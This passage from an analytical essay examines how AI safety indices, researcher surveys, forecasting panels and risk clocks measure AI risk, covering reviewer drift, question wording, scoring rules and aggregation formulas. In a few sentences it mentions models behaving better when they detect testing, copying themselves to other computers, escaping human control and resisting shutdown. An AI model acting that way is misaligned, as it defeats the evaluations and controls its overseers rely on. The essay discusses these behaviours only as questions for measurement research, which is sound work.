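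An index should therefore concentrate its vignettes in the range where most companies score. No company had an overall grade above C+ in Summer 2026, so that index would gain more from another vignette between Cedar and Maple than from one above Willow. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand 2007) introduced methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

If all current reviewers rate the vignettes, the shift of 0.3 combines the returning members' stricter standards with the effect of any newcomers. This combined shift is the right correction for Alder's grade, because the same reviewers gave that grade. Finding out whether individual reviewers have changed their standards would require comparing only the returning members' ratings.

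### When the same tests deserve a lower grade

If Alder's testing has not changed but its newest model can discover software flaws that nobody knew about, at least part of the lower grade could be deserved.

Vignettes that don't mention what the model can do would hide this. Reviewers would picture a typical model of the day, which is more dangerous in the second edition, and might mark the vignettes down by the same 0.5 as Alder. Anyone applying the correction would then attribute the whole fall to stricter reviewers and conclude that nothing was wrong at Alder. The three vignettes therefore begin with what the chatbot can and cannot do, so that reviewers in 2030 grade the testing of the same chatbot as reviewers in 2026.

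Even after correction with these vignettes, Alder's grade can't show whether its testing changed, because the grade also depends on its model, which is now more capable. The index should therefore ask reviewers to grade separately how adequate Alder's testing is for the model it now sells and how adequate the same testing would be for the chatbot in the vignettes. If Alder's model in the first edition was about as capable as that chatbot, both grades would have been 2.3 in that edition.

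| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the model Alder now sells (current-standard score) | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Grade for the same testing of the vignettes' chatbot | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Correction for the fall in the vignettes | 0 | +0.3 |
| Fixed-standard score | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The fixed-standard score is the grade the first panel would have given Alder's testing for a model of the original capability. It hasn't changed because the testing hasn't changed. The current-standard score shows that today's reviewers find the testing less adequate for today's model. It is 0.5 lower, 0.2 because the model is more capable and 0.3 because reviewers would now be stricter about any model.

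Economists similarly report wages in both current and constant prices. A reader needs the fixed-standard score to judge whether Alder has improved its testing. To decide whether to trust Alder's latest model, the reader needs the current-standard score, and would be badly misled by the fixed-standard one. An index that publishes only one number can't serve both purposes, and at present readers can't tell which number they are getting.

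The vignettes can't show whether the reviewers were right to become stricter. Suppose researchers discover that models often behave better when they detect that they're being tested. Maple's three weeks of tests would then be less convincing, even for the old chatbot, and a careful reviewer would lower its grade. This is still coder drift, because the thing rated hasn't changed, but it comes from better knowledge rather than a gloomier mood. The fixed-standard score removes both kinds of drift, while the current-standard score keeps them. Telling them apart would require asking reviewers why they lowered a vignette's grade. A reviewer who can name the discovery has a better reason for the lower grade than one who only feels that the company should have done more.

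Stating the chatbot's abilities doesn't fully determine how dangerous it is either. If most organizations have repaired their known flaws by 2030, a chatbot that can exploit only those flaws will do less harm than it would have in 2026. The vignettes could state how well defended the outside world is, but each added detail makes them longer and gives reviewers more to interpret.

The second grade is also harder to give than the first, because reviewers have to imagine Alder's tests applied to a model it no longer sells. Some new tests would make no sense for the old chatbot. If Alder starts checking whether its model can copy itself to other computers, it may get no credit on the fixed-standard score, because the old chatbot plainly couldn't do that. The longer an index keeps the same reference model, the more good practice its fixed-standard scores will leave out. It will eventually need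 new vignettes with a more capable model.

### Memory and replacement

Memory can hide a change in reviewers' standards when they regrade vignettes, as it can when they regrade old files. If reviewers repeat the C they remember giving Maple, the index will overstate how much the companies have declined. The patients' unstable ratings suggest that they were not just repeating remembered answers after a few months. But they rated 16 invented people, and a reviewer for the index who grades only three companies a year may remember them much better.

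An index can make the vignettes harder to recognise. King and colleagues recommend randomising their order and changing the names to suit the respondent, and an index could rename its companies in each edition. Changing the facts is riskier. Replacing "three weeks" with "20 days" might seem harmless, but four weeks could deserve a higher grade. The index could also write a larger pool of vignettes and show each reviewer a different selection, as V-Dem does, but with only seven reviewers, the average for each vignette would depend on two or three people.

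A better check is to include a few new vignettes alongside the old ones. Before the first edition, the index's staff would write two versions of Maple that describe different but equally good practices, and have outside graders confirm that they deserve the same grade. The panel would rate one version in every edition and the other only in, say, the third. If the familiar version still gets a 2.0 and the unfamiliar one gets a 1.6, the panel's standards have probably shifted by 0.4, and panelists are repeating the old grade from memory. The outside graders' standards don't matter much, because they only have to judge the two versions equal at the start.

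Replacing a vignette is more expensive than writing a new one. Suppose an index drops Maple after the second edition, when its grade was 1.7, and uses a new company called Rowan in the third. If Rowan gets a 1.9, nobody can say whether standards have loosened or Rowan is simply a better company. The reviewers have to rate both in at least one edition to connect them. If they give Maple a 1.6 and Rowan a 1.9 in the third edition, and Rowan a 1.7 in the fourth, the total shift since the first edition is

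(1.6 − 2.0) + (1.7 − 1.9) = −0.6

Each such connection adds some error. If each is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others, a chain of four is typically off by 0.2, which is as large as the part of Alder's decline that needed explaining. The index should therefore replace only one or two vignettes at a time and keep a few for as long as their wording still makes sense. V-Dem replaces its worst-performing vignettes, which suits its main purpose because a confusing vignette is of little use for comparing coders. But for tracking drift, a slightly confusing vignette with ten years of ratings may be more useful than a clear new one.

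The need for secrecy also limits how long an index can use a vignette. If an index published Willow's description, companies could copy its phrases into their own safety reports, and reviewers might come to treat it as the official definition of an A. But readers have reason to distrust a correction based on texts they can't see. Examination boards face the same problem with questions they want to reuse. An index could keep each vignette confidential while using it, then publish it with all its past grades after retiring it.

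## Surveys, forecasts and clocks that rate AI's risk to society

Reviewers can grade the same vignettes or old evidence files twice, which helps to detect drift. People who rate the danger AI poses to society have no such file, since most of what they are judging hasn't happened. Their answers, whether probabilities, dates or clock settings, can drift as easily as grades do.

### Thousands of researchers, several wordings

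AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the latest published figures are from 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two conferences and a response rate of 17%.

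The main question about timing was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round.

A date produced this way can be unstable. If half the researchers were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2100, the averaged curve would stay at 50% for 65 years, and one person switching answers could move the date by decades.

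The team also gave different wordings to random groups of respondents.

| Question in 2023 | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do all human work? | Every task: 2047 | Every occupation: 2116 |
| How long until a 50% chance that they can do every task? | Respondents name a year for each probability: 17 years | Respondents name a probability for each year: 34 years |
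| Share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | From any AI advances: 47% | From humans' inability to control AI: 51% |
| The same share, with a time limit | No limit: 47% | Within 100 years: 41% |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates in the first row should be nearly the same. But only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know whether these differences explain the 69-year gap.

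The third row is also odd, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the second figure should be lower than the first. The difference of four points could be chance, but the median answer doubled, from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps as soon as half of them answer 10% or more.

For the same reason, a median can stay the same while the answers change. On a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But from 2022 to 2023, the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

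Wording may have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people believe.

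These effects make the level of any one answer hard to trust. They distort comparisons over time less, because a wording that inflates answers equally in every round doesn't affect the difference between rounds, just as a consistently harsh coder doesn't. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical for this reason.

### Who answers and what they worry about

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptics stay away, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole. Selection could also have the opposite effect, because such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General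 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

AI Impacts has good evidence that the 5% median doesn't come from worried people being more likely to take the survey. Its invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who start the survey finish it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This last result supports Dietterich's complaint as much as it weakens it, because people who have hardly considered the subject have little to base a probability on and may give 5% mainly because the question mentions extinction.

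For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked over 4,000 researchers an open question that didn't suggest an answer: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main theme of the responses. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4%.

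The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a harm that seems more probable. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The team points out that a scenario can rank high because it seems likely, disastrous, or both. If deepfakes fell in a later ranking, the ranking wouldn't show whether researchers thought them less likely or less harmful.

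A survey of national security experts has a similar ambiguity. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology asked 111 experts about AI's risks and benefits, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Its announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. That answer depends on both how much risk the experts perceive and how much they would accept. A larger majority next year could mean that they see more danger or that they tolerate less of it.

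### Reading a change between rounds

A change between two rounds can reflect new evidence, different respondents, different wording or a shift in attention. The 13-year drop in AI Impacts' forecast is one of the easier changes to interpret because the wording hardly changed. The 2023 round added four venues, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the whole sample.

The remaining explanations for the earlier dates are new evidence and increased attention. ChatGPT and two well-publicized open letters about AI's dangers came out between the survey rounds. If the letters had made researchers generally gloomier, their mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes should have risen, but it fell. New evidence of progress is therefore a better explanation for the earlier dates than general alarm, though excitement about ChatGPT could also have led researchers to give earlier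 dates.

Comparing different surveys is much riskier. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, only 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future" and didn't offer stopping as an option.

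*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of an audience at a public event at Harvard with those of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median estimate (2026) of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. Several differences could help explain the gap. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, answered in ranges rather than exact numbers, saw a slightly different question, and answered over two years later.

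Surveying the same people again rules out one of these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answer scale compares AI with past technologies, where 7 is like credit cards, 8 like electricity and 9 like agriculture.

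Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Neither new members nor new wording can explain those rises. The averages also hide larger individual changes, since 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

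The same people may still have changed their standards. One respondent might now expect more from AI, while another might expect the same effects as before but now rate them a 9. Another forecast from the same round suggests that respondents were at least partly reacting to evidence. The institute asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI models could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported a result of 3.1 hours. Progress was faster than the panel expected, so a rise in its other forecasts was reasonable and may even have been too small.

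The institute asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Despite its title, the post contains no repeated forecast of AI timelines, so these medians are a baseline that can't show a change until the institute asks again.

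The dates are also less certain than they look, because respondents assumed that the milestone arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of the milestone by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the one from AI Impacts' 2023 survey by coincidence, since AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and combined the answers differently.

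Summaries can easily drop the phrase "most of the panel would agree". The institute's first report in 2025 gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noted that the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert could be sure that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it has. The institute corrected the wording, but a reader who compared the original 23% with a true probability from a later round would wrongly conclude that the forecast had changed.

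Attention remains the hardest explanation to test. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). A survey that month might have produced higher estimates than one in August. Some of that increase would be sensible, because an insider may know things that outsiders don't, but some would come only from the news coverage.

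### Clocks

Two organizations express AI's risk to society as a single reading on a dial. The International Institute for Management Development (IMD), a Swiss business school, introduced its AI Safety Clock in September 2024, when a team at one of its research centres set it at 29 minutes to midnight, according to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*. The team moved it three minutes closer to midnight that December (IMD, 2024). By September 2025 it stood at 20 minutes after a four-minute move, the largest so far (IMD, 2025). IMD moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026), and its *AI Safety Clock* page still shows that reading.

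IMD says the clock shows the risk of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The clock tracks how well AI reasons, how independently it works, how much it can affect the physical world, and how regulation is changing. The first three mostly measure what AI can do, so they will keep moving the hands forward as models improve. This will happen even in a year when companies learn to control their models better, unless IMD gives regulation enough weight to offset the other three.

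The model for IMD's clock is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set since 1947. Its Science and Security Board chooses the time after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In January 2026 the Science and Security Board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the threats that had worsened. The four-second move reflects all of these threats together, so it doesn't show how much the board's view of AI changed.

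Both clocks attract attention, which is much of their purpose, but nothing could show that either is wrong. IMD's clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, to 18 minutes before midnight, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. People could check a forecast of catastrophe for that date. But a minute on the clock is neither a length of time nor a probability, so no event in the next few years could prove that 18 minutes was too many or too few. If a new team with gloomier standards moved the hands, no one could tell whether the risk or the standards had changed.

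### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts offer the outside check that clocks and grades lack, because events eventually show who was closer. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score,

score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and reports p, expects a score of

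0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.25 if they report either 10% or 50%. Lower scores are better. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the derivative of the expected score with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

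An improper scoring rule can encourage people to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability of p would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is smallest when p is 0, so the forecaster would do best to report 0%.

AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament's 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

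| | Forecast | Brier score | Brier score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

Both groups did badly, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts did slightly better. They gave the actual result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, which is modest evidence in the experts' favour from a single question.

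Many forecasts about AI have much later deadlines. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower, and a quarter put it at 81% or higher.

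Early results on questions about whether an event will happen by a given date can flatter forecasters who tend to say yes. If the date is 2040, the question can be settled as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't be settled as "no" until 2040. Scoring only the questions settled so far therefore gives too much weight to events that happened. Questions with short deadlines avoid this problem because both answers arrive at about the same time.

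Scoring forecasts against outcomes could also reveal a shift shared by all the experts, which comparing their grades with one another cannot. Suppose a panel becomes gloomier and adds ten percentage points to the probability of every bad event. The events would then happen less often than the panel predicted. But if about 30% of them happen, an 80% chance of detecting the shift would require about 165 independent questions. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, but many have distant deadlines, and questions about AI are far from independent because one unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen of them at once.

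### From mathematics contests to catastrophes

In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The experts' better forecast about the Olympiad supports their higher figure only a little. It suggests they had a better sense of how fast AI would improve, but extinction also depends on whether capable systems escape human control, whether anyone could stop them and how governments respond.

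Waiting for the outcome would hardly help either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, the superforecasters will have given that result a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The ratio between them is only 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either group. It would take about 113 separate risks with the same pair of estimates, none of them ending in extinction, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

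Surveying more experts would not solve this problem. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A larger sample would measure the average opinion more precisely, but individual experts would be just as unsure.

Conditional questions can tie part of the disagreement to near-term events. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if particular near-term results occurred. Suppose one forecaster says that the risk of catastrophe would rise from 1% to 5% if AI models took over most AI research by 2028, and another says it would stay at 1%. By 2028 both will know whether that has happened. They will still disagree about what it implies for the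 risk, but the first forecaster has stated in advance which evidence should change the estimate. If that forecaster moves to 5% without the evidence, the change has some other cause, perhaps mood.

Democracy ratings are easier to check than estimates of extinction risk. If archives opened in 2040 show that a government secretly censored newspapers in 2020, V-Dem's coders can lower their ratings for 2020, and researchers can see how far off the originals were. No archive will show whether 5% was the right estimate of extinction risk to give in 2023. Researchers can only test what that estimate implied about nearer events, such as how often AI models would resist being shut down. Respondents must state those implications when they give the estimate, because people who already know what happened can fit almost any estimate to it.

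## How weights and aggregation rules change the result

Unlike a clock reading, which is a single judgment, most indices combine many judgments using a formula that someone has to choose. This aggregation rule gets less attention than the experts do, though the same grades can produce a passing score under one rule and a zero under another.

The political scientists Munck and Verkuilen argued in 2002 that an index's aggregation rule should follow from the concept the index measures. As Knutsen and colleagues summarise their advice, indicators that matter more to the concept should get more weight, and if a high score is impossible without certain qualities, the index should multiply them instead of averaging them. Multiplying makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero, whereas averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Munck and Verkuilen also warned against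 using the unweighted average simply because it is the default.

### Half a sum and half a product

V-Dem's electoral index uses both rules. It has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), freedom of expression (E), the share of adults with the right to vote (S) and whether officials are elected (O).

index = ½ × (C/4 + A/4 + E/4 + S/8 + O/8) + ½ × (C × A × E × S × O)

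Coppedge and colleagues see a reason to multiply the components, because the right to vote means little if the opposition can't run. They also see a reason to add them, because Switzerland before 1971, where people without the vote could still organise and protest, was more democratic than Italy under Mussolini. The researchers had no strong reason to prefer either rule, so they gave the two equal weight.

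Because of the product, the same abuse lowers the index more in some countries than in others. A country with full marks for S and O and 0.8 on the other three parts has an index of 0.68. If its government restricts the press and E drops to 0.4, the index falls by 0.18. In a country that differs only in scoring 0.2 for clean elections, the same drop in E lowers the index by 0.08.

The Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral index, P, with a score for civil liberties and checks on the executive, L:

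index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with a P of 0.5 and a perfect L would score 0.5. The exponent is therefore about 1.585, since 0.75 × 0.5^1.585 + 0.25 ≈ 0.5. A drop of 0.1 in L then lowers the index by 0.06 where P is 0.8, but by only 0.03 where P is 0.2. This is one reason weaker oversight by Congress could lower the American score so much.

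The formula also affects how coder drift would appear in the index. V-Dem estimates C, A and E on an unbounded scale and converts them to 0–1 with a bell curve, which shrinks differences near 0 and 1. Suppose drift lowers all three in every country by a tenth of a standard deviation on the unbounded scale, while S and O stay at 1.

| C, A and E before the shift | Index before the shift | Fall in the index |
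|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.038 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.019 |

A uniform shift would therefore lower scores most in countries with intermediate scores. Knutsen and colleagues found that clear declines between 2012 and 2022 were more common among these countries than in the most democratic quarter. This pattern doesn't help distinguish real backsliding from drift, because either could produce it.

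V-Dem's choice of formula makes little difference to which countries score higher. Coppedge and colleagues compared the electoral index with five alternatives, including a pure sum and a pure product, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The formulas differed mainly in their average scores, which were lower the more a formula relied on multiplication. But the correlations largely reflect the large gaps between democracies and dictatorships, so they don't show that the formulas give similar results for a worldwide change of a few hundredths, which is what the dispute over backsliding is about. *Should We Care (More) About Data Aggregation* (2019) found that the shape of the formula systematically changes scores at both ends of the scale, by enough to alter the results of research that uses them.

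### Carrying uncertainty into the index

Putting only best estimates into the formula would make the index look more certain than the scores it combines. To avoid this, V-Dem takes 600 of the measurement model's draws for each indicator and runs a factor analysis on each set, which extracts what related indicators have in common. This gives a range of plausible scores for parts of the index, such as freedom of expression. V-Dem then takes 900 draws of each part and applies the formula to each set, which gives 900 values of the index. It publishes their median with a 68% margin, as it does for single indicators.

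This method carries random error through to the index well, but not error that different indicators share. V-Dem models each indicator separately, so a mistake about censorship and a mistake about election fraud are unrelated in the draws. If C, A and E are each typically off by 0.05 and the errors are independent, the sum in the first half of the formula is typically off by 0.022. If gloomy coders push all three in the same direction, the sum is off by 0.038, and the published margin doesn't allow for this shared error.

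### The AI Safety Index under other rules

The Future of Life Institute takes a plain average of its six domain scores. The table shows the Summer 2026 results under other rules, calculated from the published letter grade for each domain. The geometric mean multiplies the six values and takes the sixth root, which keeps the result on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Company | Published score | Average of letters | Geometric mean of letters | Lowest letter |
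|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | F |

The averages in the third column are all lower than the published scores because each letter grade is counted as the lowest score that earns it. This changes the order of some companies. Alibaba has the higher average because it has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in Governance and Accountability, but Z.ai's published score is higher by 0.01.

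Six companies fall to zero under the geometric mean because they got an F in Existential Safety, which is counted as zero. But an F covers any domain score below 0.7, so the reviewers may have given these companies scores above zero. Z.ai's published total is so far above the total calculated from its letter grades that its three Fs must stand for scores averaging at least 0.3.

Even with exact scores, a geometric mean would be very unstable near the bottom of the scale. Suppose five reviewers all give Meta an F for existential safety. If one changes the grade to a D-, the domain score rises from 0 to 0.14. Meta's average rises by 0.02, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.85.

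The zero is also arbitrary. If the institute counted an F as 1 and an A as 5, every arithmetic average would rise by one point. But Meta's geometric mean would be 1.96, equivalent to 0.96 on the old scale instead of 0. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) matches geometric rules with positive quantities on scales such as kilograms, where zero means none. The institute's grades aren't on such a scale, because an F doesn't mean that a company has no safety at all.

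Each rule rests on a view of what makes a company safe. Under a plain average, a full letter grade in Information Sharing counts as much as one in Existential Safety, so a company can make up for having no plan to control advanced AI by publishing more about its models. That is reasonable if the index measures general responsibility, but hard to accept if it measures the risk of catastrophe. With a geometric mean, a strong grade can still offset a weak one, but the weaker the grade, the harder it is to offset. Raising Google DeepMind's D in Existential Safety to a D+ would increase its geometric mean by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for raising its B- in Information Sharing to a B. Under a plain average, each change would add 0.05.

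The strictest rule uses a company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade, on the view that a company is only as safe as its weakest domain. The Democracy Matrix, a project that measures the quality of democracies, uses such a rule only rarely. The rule's result doesn't depend on where the scale starts, but it leaves out most of the evidence. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, and neither could raise its score without improving in Existential Safety.

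The aggregation rule can also change a trend. Anthropic's average barely moved between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but its letter grade rose in its weakest domain, Existential Safety, and fell in its strongest, Information Sharing. For the same average, a geometric mean is higher when the scores are more even. Anthropic's geometric mean was 2.53 in Winter 2025, and the published letter grades and total place it between 2.53 and 2.61 in Summer 2026. The same grades from the same reviewers may therefore show almost no change under one rule and an improvement under the other.

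### Equal weights and unequal influence

The institute weights the domains equally, but they don't have equal influence on the ranking. In Existential Safety, the best and worst letter grades are only 1.3 points apart, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points in the other domains. A domain in which nearly every company fails can't do much to separate them, whatever its weight. Raising the weight may not give a domain the intended influence either, because *Ratings and Rankings* found that correlations between indicators usually prevent developers from achieving the importance they want this way.

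Weights can also change between editions. The OECD suggests keeping them fixed to track change over time, and updating them to set priorities or define best practice. The AI Safety Index is meant to do both. Its weights between domains are fixed, but reviewers can change their own weights within a domain without telling anyone.

### Trying many versions of the index

No aggregation rule or set of weights is clearly correct, so the OECD recommends testing how much these choices affect the results. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results vary when the choices change. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause most of the variation.

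The method starts with a list of reasonable alternatives to the choices made in building the index. In each run, a computer picks from the list at random, so it might leave out one indicator, fill a gap with an estimate instead of a zero, rescale the indicators, and replace the average with a geometric mean. For an expert index, it should also vary the set of coders. The computer then ranks the countries or companies, and repeats the process many times. The index's makers can report the range of ranks for each country or company, and see how much that range would shrink if they settled one of the choices. No analysis can cover every source of uncertainty, so COINr's *Sensitivity analysis*, part of a guide to software for building indices, advises varying the assumptions that have plausible alternatives.

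A small test of this kind can be done by hand for the AI Safety Index. The first version takes the average of the letter grades. Six more each leave out one domain, six each double the weight of one domain, and the last weights every domain by its number of indicators, for a total of 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta take the first four places in all of them. Alibaba is fifth or sixth, and Z.ai and xAI range from fifth to seventh. xAI reaches fifth place when Current Harms is left out, because it got an F there while Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C-.

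The top three places are stable for a simple reason. Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. (The unrounded scores leave one exception. OpenAI leads narrowly in Risk Assessment, so an index that counted almost nothing else would put it first.)

Outsiders can't test how changing the reviewers would affect the ranking, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but they can estimate it. Suppose the published scores are exactly right, five reviewers grade each domain, and each grade is typically off by half a point. A new panel with the same standards would still put Alibaba above Z.ai about 47% of the time, xAI above Alibaba about 4% of the time, and Z.ai above Meta less than 0.1% of the time. The institute could test the effect directly by leaving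 out each of its seven reviewers in turn and publishing the seven rankings.

The OECD gives a larger example, the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators of how they create and use technology. The OECD applies three aggregation rules to 23 countries, weighting the indicators equally each time. The first rule takes the arithmetic mean of the indicators, and the second takes the geometric mean. The third compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each is ahead, regardless of the margin.

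| Country | Average | Geometric mean | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 20 | 22 |

South Korea had four times Finland's figure for patents but only 4.8 on the internet indicator, where Finland had 200. An arithmetic average lets the high patent score make up for the low internet score, but a geometric mean largely doesn't. Switching between the two moves a country by three places on average. The top four and bottom five countries move by no more than three places, so any larger moves are in the middle of the table.

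These tests can't detect a common shift in standards, because every version of the index uses the same grades.

### Where ratings of companies disagree

Finance offers a good test of which choices matter most, because several agencies rate the same companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record but make different choices in doing so. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014 and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

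The agencies may disagree for three reasons. They may cover different subjects, for example if only one considers lobbying (scope). They may measure the same subject differently, for example if one rates labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits (measurement). Or they may disagree about how much each subject matters (weight).

To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated each agency's weights from its ratings. For each pair of agencies, they counted differences from categories that only one agency covered as scope. They then applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the shared categories and counted the resulting difference as measurement. They attributed the rest of the difference between the two ratings to weights.

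| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
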